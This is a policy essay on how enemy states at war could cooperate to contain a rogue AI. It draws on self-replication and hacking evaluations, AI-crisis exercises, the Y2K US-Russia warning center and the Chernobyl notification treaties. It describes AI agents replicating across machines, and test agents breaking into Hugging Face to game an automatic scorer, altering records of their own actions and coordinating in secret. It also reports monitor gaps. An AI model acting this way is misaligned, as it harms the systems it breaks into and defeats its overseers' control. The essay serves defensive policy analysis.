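# How States at War Could Jointly Contain a Rogue AI

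## What a rogue AI is and why enemy states would have to act together

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of every human who ought to control it and resists attempts to stop it. In a joint containment, states at war with each other would cooperate just far enough to stop a rogue AI that none of them controls and that runs on computers in both sides' territory. No states have ever done this, so the evidence comes from tests and accidents with AI systems in 2025 and 2026, and from older cases in which enemies or rivals faced a common danger, such as reactor accidents, epidemics and terrorism.

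An AI goes rogue when its developers and operators lose control of it, meaning they can no longer direct it or shut it down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the term now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Loss of control differs from misuse, such as when a criminal or an army sends an AI system to attack a network, because somebody can in principle still call off a misused AI. The people under attack may be unable to tell for some time whether anyone still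 controls the AI.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has that file and enough compute (the specialized chips and data centers that run advanced AI) can start a copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a capable Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The model runs on two high-end chips that cloud companies rent out for $5 to $8 an hour. The most capable models need far more hardware.

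Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading and acting, then removing its running copies. If the AI runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can do this alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an emergency brake that OpenAI has built for this purpose. An AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The brake works only on servers that OpenAI runs. Once copies run on other people's computers, somebody has to find and disable every one.

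A government can order a power company to cut off a data center, or send police to seize the machines, only on its own territory. If copies of the AI are running in two countries and one country removes every copy from its networks, the copies in the other keep working and can break back in. Each government's success therefore depends on what the other does, even if the two aren't talking to each other.

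A state could try to act alone by more drastic means. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that one government could in principle take quickly and without anyone's consent: setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing a specialized AI to combat the rogue one. In wartime, the enemy would have good reason to treat any of these as an attack. They would also hit hospitals and power grids along with the rogue system. Cooperation is slower and politically harder, but it lets each side switch off specific machines that it already controls.

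### How close current systems come

To survive outside its developer's control, an AI system would have to break into suitable computers, install a working copy of itself there, and repeat this faster than people could remove the copies. It would also have to be disposed to do so. The evidence on ability is now fairly strong, but there is much less evidence on disposition.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most direct test of self-replication in the first half of 2026. They placed an AI agent on one machine, with a deliberately vulnerable server beside it. They told the agent to break into the server, copy over a set of model weights and the software needed to run them, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries. The open Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models, which have no access to theirs, copied Qwen's.

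| Model | Release | Successful copies, refusals excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |

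Copies could also make further copies. In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. With no further human input, it moved to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, leaving a working copy on each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy taking between 30 and 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intrusion.

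One overlooked country would matter because a single surviving copy there could multiply quickly. If, for illustration, every copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeed, the population grows by a third each hour, and one copy becomes about a thousand in a day. That is surely too fast for the real internet, because it assumes an endless supply of easy targets. The experiment's servers each had one simple weakness, no defensive software, and login details where an intruder would find them, and the agents did not have to search for a target. Outside the laboratory, a system would first have to find vulnerable machines with the right chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely bottleneck. The models also refused often. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, declined 77 of its 124 runs on the first server.

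A newer test shows how hard the targets can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models, published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no weak route planted for the model to find, and outside security experts reviewed its design.

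GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to hold for much longer. As recently as April, the best result on record was from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

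The test had several limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result does not describe the public versions. It does bear on a rogue AI, which would hardly keep its own safeguards on.
- No security team was watching or fighting back. The test therefore gives no information on whether a model could stay hidden or hold on to its access, and a rogue AI would need to do both.
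- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since it measures what the models did in one environment. The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, among other things, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. But in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges. It solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

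Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so their work doesn't show whether a system would do any of this unprompted. They also cite AISI's 2025 finding that measured ability at self-replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years without a single spontaneous attempt. More worrying incidents have followed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the best-known case, in July, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These agents overstepped the limits of tasks they had been given, which is less extreme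 than working to keep themselves running against everyone's wishes, but a defender might have trouble telling the difference in the first hours.

Nobody has yet shown a leading closed model copying its own weights off its developer's servers and finding enough chips elsewhere to run on. Downloadable models face no such obstacle, because their weights are already public. AISI found in 2026 that they trail closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that lag holds, models with roughly the skill that beat Zero Energy will be free to download in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned, however, that its figure might not apply to the sharp jumps that closed models had begun to make.

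### The dispute over how likely it is

Several Anthropic researchers have warned that a rogue AI could destroy humanity, Axios reports, and many in the field have for years put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that one researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology's makers earnestly believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. Anthropic has listed such dangers in the prospectus for its stock market launch.

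The governments that would have to act have been dismissive in public. Beijing has called some warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. President Trump has said that there will always be something to stop the machines ("We'll have a little gear. Boom."), but no such device exists for a system with copies in many places.

China is preparing for AI emergencies despite its charge of fearmongering. Its authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a national standards committee has issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. In September 2026 the government published a new safety framework that raises the question of whether AI's "self-accelerating trend" could carry it beyond human control. Xi Jinping has told Trump that AI must stay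 under human control. China therefore seems to object more to the proposed slowdown than to the idea that AI is dangerous. This is somewhat encouraging for joint containment, which does not require a slowdown.

Others expect trouble on a smaller scale. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent and that countries should build resilience to them. Defenders' daily experience fits this view better than it fits the extinction warnings. People direct the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen a "marked rise" in these attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

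Much of the disagreement is over disposition, where the evidence is thinnest. The replication and hacking results are strong evidence that an AI system could spread by itself, but they do little to show whether the result would be occasional damaging outbreaks or human extinction. That uncertainty matters less for planning than it might seem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Joint containment is useful only while control can still be regained, and two governments could need each other's help to remove a rogue system even if it did not threaten extinction.

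### What open war changes

Even in peacetime, arrangements for cooperation are limited. The United States and China agreed at a summit between Trump and Xi on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke doubts that it will be enough, and recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair, even though the two countries were not at war.

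War makes it harder for states to recognize a rogue AI and warn each other about it. States at war usually close their embassies in each other's capitals, so the diplomats who would carry a warning have gone home. Each side is also attacking the other's networks, so security teams who find an intruder will assume that the enemy sent it. The first traces of a human attacker and an AI agent may look the same, because both mostly get in through ordinary security weaknesses.

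Any warning that does get through will look like a trick, because it would ask the enemy to disconnect networks or power down data centers in the middle of a war, which is just what an attacker would want. Complying could also weaken the enemy's own military, since armed forces now rely on AI that may run in those same data centers. And a government that believes the rogue system is hurting its enemy more than itself may be tempted to wait.

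Waiting is dangerous when a rogue AI can copy itself within an hour. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that complete improvisation would probably be too slow for an AI crisis, and that states should prepare tools for specific situations in advance. The argument is even stronger for states at war, because they can hardly negotiate procedures once both the fighting and the AI's spread have begun.

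### The stages of a response

Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and find gaps in each. Governments and companies have no common framework for recognizing the warning signs. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools may be too weak to contain an advanced system, and containment may fail altogether if the AI has gained control of large resources before anyone notices.

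Their recommendations, which include shared definitions, regular exercises, tracking of compute and better international coordination, presuppose governments that are willing to work together. Between enemies, escalation alone breaks up into several jobs, each of which can fail separately, and the war itself becomes a problem to manage. The work then runs in this order:

1. Establish what is happening, and in particular whether the intruder is a rogue AI or an enemy weapon.
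2. Warn the enemy, including about failures that a government would rather hide.
3. Find a channel that still works and that the other side will believe.
4. Share enough evidence to convince the enemy without giving away military secrets.
5. Cut the networks through which the system spreads.
6. Shut down the computers on which it runs, including those that a state at war would want to keep.
7. Keep the war from wrecking the effort, by holding the two sides' forces apart or by pausing the fighting where joint work requires it.

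## Telling a rogue AI from an enemy attack

When a government at war finds an intruder in its power grid or military networks, it has to work out whether the intruder is the enemy, criminals, or an AI that nobody controls. This is called attribution, and it is slow and uncertain even when every suspect is human. The government may want to strike back if the enemy is responsible, but it needs the enemy's help if the intruder is a rogue AI.

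### How attribution works

Investigators combine several kinds of evidence because an intruder can fake most kinds individually. Each kind is weaker when the intruder may be an AI.

| Evidence | What it normally reveals | What changes with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure: the servers, web addresses and accounts the intruder works from | Links to earlier attacks, or to whoever paid the bills | It may work from hijacked or free services that nobody paid for |
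| Code | Reused tools and the habits of particular programmers | It can write new tools for each target, or imitate a known group's |
| Timing | Working hours, holidays, coordination with military operations | It works around the clock, but so does an AI that the enemy controls |
| Behavior | Whether the aim is spying, sabotage or ransom | The aim may make no sense for a state or a criminal |
| Human intelligence: informants and intercepted messages | Who gave the order | There may have been no order |

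Spies can still provide indirect evidence. If a rogue AI acted on its own, there is no attack order for them to report, but they might report that the enemy's own officials are surprised and are hurrying to clean up their networks.

It is much easier to tell whether an AI is doing the hacking than whether anybody is directing it. Within days of the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived working environments, while the intruder's control points kept moving automatically among public web services. The company did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a downloadable one without any, and both guesses implied that somebody had chosen to misuse an AI. The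 agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not know what the agents were doing.

Both armies in a war will probably be using AI agents, so an attack that moves at machine speed and never tires could still come from the enemy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of about fifty experts, warns that even short-lived autonomy in AI systems could make attacks harder to attribute. It suggests that governments write plans for such crises and include attacks by AI agents in their exercises.

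### Signs that nobody is in control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to spot approaching threats. It lists seven warning signs in an AI system's behavior:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
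- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behavior:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help that nobody approved.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation.
- **Model and behavior drift:** gradually losing its safe behavior over successive rounds of deployment.

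The institute combines these with a scale from 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, where controls have broken down and corrections no longer work. The features of level 4 include three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

A government under attack would see few of these signs. Scheming, misgeneralization and drift are visible mainly to people, usually the developer, who can read the model's reasoning or compare the model with earlier versions. The easiest signs to see from outside are self-preservation and resource acquisition. For example, an intruder might reinstall itself after every removal, or seek out AI chips and ignore military secrets. But the enemy could still be responsible, because military hacking tools also hide, collect passwords and resist removal. The institute designed its list to track how close AI systems are coming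 to loss of control, and the list is less suited to identifying an attacker.

The location of an intrusion is probably better evidence of its source. An enemy weapon should follow the enemy's military plans and mostly spare the enemy's own networks. A rogue AI would go wherever it found weak security and useful computers, including in neutral countries and the enemy's own data centers. But only the enemy can confirm what is happening in its data centers, so a government may have to ask the enemy before it can determine the source.

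### The Hugging Face intrusion as a detection case

The developer could also quickly tell a rogue AI from an enemy attack, if it is watching its models. OpenAI was not watching when its agents broke out of a test environment that had no direct internet access. It was running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that its public products carry. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems and took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code.

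Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Together with Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Forlini gives the following sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
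| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the agents and decide that the test can continue |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
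| July 21 | OpenAI says so in public |

OpenAI therefore recognized its own agents only a week after the attack's peak ended, shortly after asking the victim about the damage. Agents were also still active inside OpenAI. On July 19 they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details connected with its security monitoring.

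OpenAI has since rebuilt that monitoring and, according to Axios, says the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in if the team had acted. But this is OpenAI's own estimate of how a new system would have handled a past case, and the people who received the June alert misjudged it. Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. In a test on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, it missed 20 every time and reliably caught only 8.

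The agents' motive took longer still to establish. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had gone after the solutions to the test. Five weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a different motive in about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. An outside government would not have had those records, and might well have concluded from the stolen passwords and code that a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

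The case has several marks of level 4 on the institute's scale. The agents acquired resources without permission, altered records of their own actions, coordinated in secret and did real harm. Yet OpenAI was still able to shut down the research prototype, so a high score doesn't establish that an AI is beyond everyone's control. When an incident scores high, a government should probably ask AI developers, starting with its own, to check their systems before it blames an enemy.

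Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government would want to install and test such a model before a crisis, particularly if war might cut it off from foreign AI companies.

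### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how US officials and analysts handled this uncertainty in an exercise that RAND held four times, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Across all runs, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, seven of them as senior principals, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest. The fourth run had only officials.

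In the first turn, the players learned that a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were being reported around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. They had to advise the president anyway, and their advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

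- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would keep China from moving in other places, such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the spread.

The players saw that they could not do all of this, because mobilizing against China in the Taiwan Strait would make it very hard to get China's close cooperation against an AI.

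In the second turn, set one week later, the players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate. All four groups now called international cooperation, including with China, vital, and wished the United States had already set up a back channel to Beijing. All four also wanted to counterattack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They still worried about China and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the crisis.

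Much of what the players wanted to do was beyond them:

- They had no quick way to attribute the attack, or to tell an accident from a deliberate act.
- They could not shut down selected machines. Nobody knew which ones were most vulnerable, and the government would have needed the help of the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign.
- They had no list of the infrastructure to unplug first, and little idea of what unplugging it would do to the economy.
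- The government could see little of the AI's behavior without information from the owners of the affected networks.
- Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so they might not even be able to coordinate a response.

Many players thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible. I think the exercise's most useful idea was what the players called "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever the attacker is. These included strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can start all of these while its investigators are still working, and none of them harms the enemy.

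The exercise made identifying the culprit easier than it would be in reality, because the organizers told the players in the second turn that a rogue AI was responsible. The results therefore show what officials might do once they are convinced, but not how anyone would convince them. Nobody played the Chinese government, and the scenario began in peacetime. If the two countries had already been at war, the players would have started with a strong suspect and forces already mobilized against it.

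### The two errors and their costs

A government can mistakenly blame the enemy for what a rogue AI did and retaliate, or it can accept an enemy's false claim that a rogue AI was responsible and hold back.

If the victim retaliates against the enemy for a rogue AI's attack, it widens the war and drives away the one government whose help it needs, while the AI keeps spreading. If it mistakes an enemy attack for a rogue AI's and holds back, the enemy goes unpunished and is probably encouraged to use the same excuse again. The victim might also disconnect its own networks to contain an AI that doesn't exist.

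A government can calculate how likely a rogue AI must be to justify holding back. Let *p* be the probability that the intruder is a rogue AI, *R* the harm from retaliating wrongly and *H* the harm from holding back wrongly. Holding back is better when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*R* + *H*). If retaliating wrongly would do nine times as much harm as holding back wrongly, any probability above 10% justifies holding back. *R* may be fairly low when the two sides are already bombing each other, since one more strike may add little harm, but it is enormous if retaliation could lead to nuclear war.

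A government usually loses little by holding back for a short time, because it can still retaliate the next day. It could lose much more if the attack threatens its ability to retaliate at all, which is why an intrusion into nuclear command networks would be so dangerous. Such an intrusion was the central case in proposals that US and Chinese security experts published in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. That would be too little time for the kind of investigation Hugging Face and OpenAI carried out. Hugging Face needed days just to work out that an AI had broken in, and OpenAI needed longer to find out whose it was.

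Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University want leaders to face this choice less often. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments don't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

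If both governments followed such rules, an AI attack on nuclear command systems would be more likely to be a malfunction. But neither could easily verify the other's compliance, and neither has publicly endorsed the proposals. Jiang's plan also includes a military hotline, on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use such a line quickly, because its officials wait for a decision from the top leadership, which "may take days if not longer".

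States could lie over a hotline. An attacker might blame a rogue AI because the excuse is easy to make and hard for the victim to disprove. The excuse could also be partly true. The attacker might have released an AI weapon on purpose and later lost control of it, or kept control and pretended to have lost it.

The victim can test an enemy's claim that it lost control of an AI against how the enemy behaves. If the claim is true, the enemy should be suffering damage too and shutting down its own machines. The claim is more believable if the enemy gave warning before anyone accused it and can offer records for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident was more believable because the admission hurt the company, agents had also broken into its own systems, and it gave outside researchers the agents' records. But the researchers' findings did not appear until August 26,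 and a wartime enemy would be unlikely to share its records so freely.

If a government misjudges who is behind the attacks, evidence of the mistake should eventually appear. If it has wrongly blamed the enemy, the intrusions will continue after it destroys the enemy's hacking units, and they will appear in countries outside the war. If it has wrongly accepted the enemy's claim that a rogue AI is responsible, the supposedly rogue system will keep avoiding the enemy's networks, and its attacks will coincide with the enemy's offensives. A government that has publicly committed itself to one explanation may be slow to notice these signs, so it would help to have a separate team look for them.

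### A precedent: the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability

At the turn of the millennium, the United States and Russia ran a joint operation to solve a similar problem, telling a computer malfunction from a nuclear attack. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and nobody knew how they would all behave when 99 became 00. US officials worried that Russia's aging early-warning system would go blank or report an attack that wasn't happening, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), leaders on either side would have had 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. False alarms had happened before. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from a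 US submarine.

The two presidents had agreed in September 1998 to build a permanent joint warning center in Russia. Because it could not be ready in time, the United States proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs. Garamone (1999), in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, reports that Russia accepted in February 1999 and might contribute its own warning data. A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Russia pulled out. Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb* (1999) reports that the United States planned to build the temporary center anyway, in case the Russians changed their minds.

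The United States and Russia agreed to share early warning data on missile launches, although this took considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *JOINT RUSSIAN-U.S. MILITARY EFFORT REFLECTS ONGOING TENSIONS*. Their defense ministers signed the agreement on September 13, 1999, after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had ended. In *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999), the Russian minister, Igor Sergeyev, still describes relations as having gone through "serious trials".

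The center cost $4.5 million and began its joint watch on December 30. Nineteen Russian officers took part. Each crew had three Americans, three Russians and two US military translators, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. If anyone launched a missile with a range of 500 kilometers or more, the crew would share the time of liftoff, the launch point, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several.

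The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* explains that the Russians saw processed US warning information but no raw data, and that Russia refused to supply its own data for fear of exposing its system's strengths and weaknesses. Russian officers could choose to pass on information by telephone.

During the watch, the crews detected no unexpected launches. They did detect three short-range Scud missiles that Russia fired into Chechnya, but these fell below the threshold. The center therefore never had to resolve a false alarm. Its record shows only that the two sides could run such an operation soon after a serious political break.

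It also did not reveal whether Russia's warning system had failed. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), Deputy Secretary John Hamre said that he didn't know, and that the Russians probably wouldn't have told him. The United States had put Russian officers in front of American screens so that they could check an alarm without admitting to a fault. Hamre was similarly guarded about an important US satellite intelligence system that had failed that same night, saying that he would not have revealed the problem until he had a fix.

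This part of the design would also work well for a rogue AI. A government could show enemy officers selected information about the AI's spread, with a short list of facts agreed in advance, and ask for nothing in return. The enemy could then check its own networks against that information without admitting any weakness. Building the arrangement before the other side agrees to join, as the Americans were ready to do, also makes sense when relations are at their worst.

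Other parts of the Year 2000 precedent apply poorly to a rogue AI. Everyone knew the date of the problem and had months to prepare. American satellites could detect whether a missile had taken off, but they cannot detect whether a human is directing a cyber intrusion. Officers could also find reassurance in the surrounding circumstances. Hamre explained that if a Russian screen had gone blank, they would have noticed that American bombers and submarines had not moved and that the president was at a public ceremony. In a war, the bombers are in the air and the president may well be in a bunker, so the same check would make an ambiguous intrusion look more like an attack.

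The permanent center in Moscow, which was meant to combine warning data from both countries, never opened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites disagreement over liability, while Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) attributes this to disputes over missile defense and trust. The temporary center had needed only a few weeks of Russian officers' time and no Russian data.

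## Warning other states of an accident: Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A government that has lost control of an AI needs to warn its enemy, even if the enemy hasn't noticed anything yet. Admitting this is embarrassing at any time, and in a war it also reveals a weakness. Governments face much the same problem after a nuclear accident. They wrote a treaty for it in 1986 because the Soviet government had kept quiet about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout.

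### How Moscow disclosed Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. At first, the plant's managers wrongly told Moscow that the reactor was intact, and the energy ministry advised that nobody needed to evacuate. By that evening, experts from a government commission had reached the site and seen that the reactor was destroyed, so Moscow's silence from then on was deliberate.

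| Date (1986) | What happened | What Moscow knew and withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 26 | The reactor explodes and burns | By evening, that the core was open to the air |
| April 27 | Buses evacuate nearly 50,000 people from the neighboring town of Pripyat | The accident itself. Moscow told neither foreign governments nor the wider Soviet public |
| April 28, morning | An alarm sounds at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant | Officials deny any knowledge when Swedish diplomats ask |
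| April 28, 9 p.m. | Soviet television reads out a statement of a few sentences: an accident has damaged a reactor, and a commission is at work | When the accident happened, the release of radiation and the evacuation |
| April 29 | Moscow reports two deaths, a leak and an evacuation. Soviet diplomats ask Swedish and West German experts how to put out a graphite fire | How much radioactive material had escaped, and where it was going |
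| May 6 | Officials hold the first detailed press conference | The full scale of the contamination |
| August 25–29 | Soviet scientists give a long and unusually frank report in Vienna | That the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, a flaw that Soviet specialists had seen at another plant in 1983 |

Forsmark is about 1,100 kilometers from Chernobyl. A worker's contaminated shoes set off the alarm there, and the staff at first suspected their own plant. Then other Swedish stations found the same radioactive material, and the wind pattern indicated that it had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet television statement came about 68 hours after the explosion.

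Other countries could have used those hours to give people iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best if taken before or shortly after exposure, and to keep cows off contaminated grass. Poland began handing out iodine on April 29, after its own monitors had detected the fallout.

### The two conventions of 1986

The Soviet Union had broken no specific treaty on warning other states of a nuclear accident, because none existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, but they were not binding. Government experts drafted two treaties in four weeks that summer. The agency's members adopted both at a special session that ended on September 26, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

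The first treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to warn other states of certain accidents involving nuclear facilities or activities under its jurisdiction or control. The duty applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

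The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must also notify the IAEA, which passes the warning on. Then it must "promptly" send details that help others protect themselves, such as the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and the steps it has taken. It need only send the data "as then available", but must add to them as the emergency develops, so a government cannot use an unfinished investigation as a reason for silence. Every member must also keep a contact point open around the clock.

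The treaty has several weaknesses:

- **The threshold is vague.** The text gives no figure for "radiological safety significance", so the government that had the accident judges whether it has to report.
- **Reporting of weapons accidents is voluntary.** The list of covered facilities and activities includes any reactor "wherever located" but omits nuclear weapons. Under a separate article, states "may" report other accidents. The five recognized nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would do so.
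- **There are no penalties.** A state that suspects a breach can ask for negotiations and, after a year without a settlement, go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But any state can opt out of both when it joins.

The treaty contains no exception for war. On paper, a belligerent owes its enemy the same warning as anyone else.

The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, sets up a procedure for requesting and offering help, though states don't have to do either. Governments tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend, and on what terms. A state that needs help, even with an accident that began elsewhere, tells the IAEA or another government directly what it needs. Each government it asks must promptly decide whether it can help, and say how much it can do and on what terms, including cost. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory.

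This arrangement would suit enemies in one respect, because foreign specialists would enter only by invitation and work under the host's direction. But the treaty provides no way to send help to a state that hasn't asked for it. That would be a serious gap with a rogue AI, because any copies left in one country would endanger others too.

### How the nuclear rules have worked since

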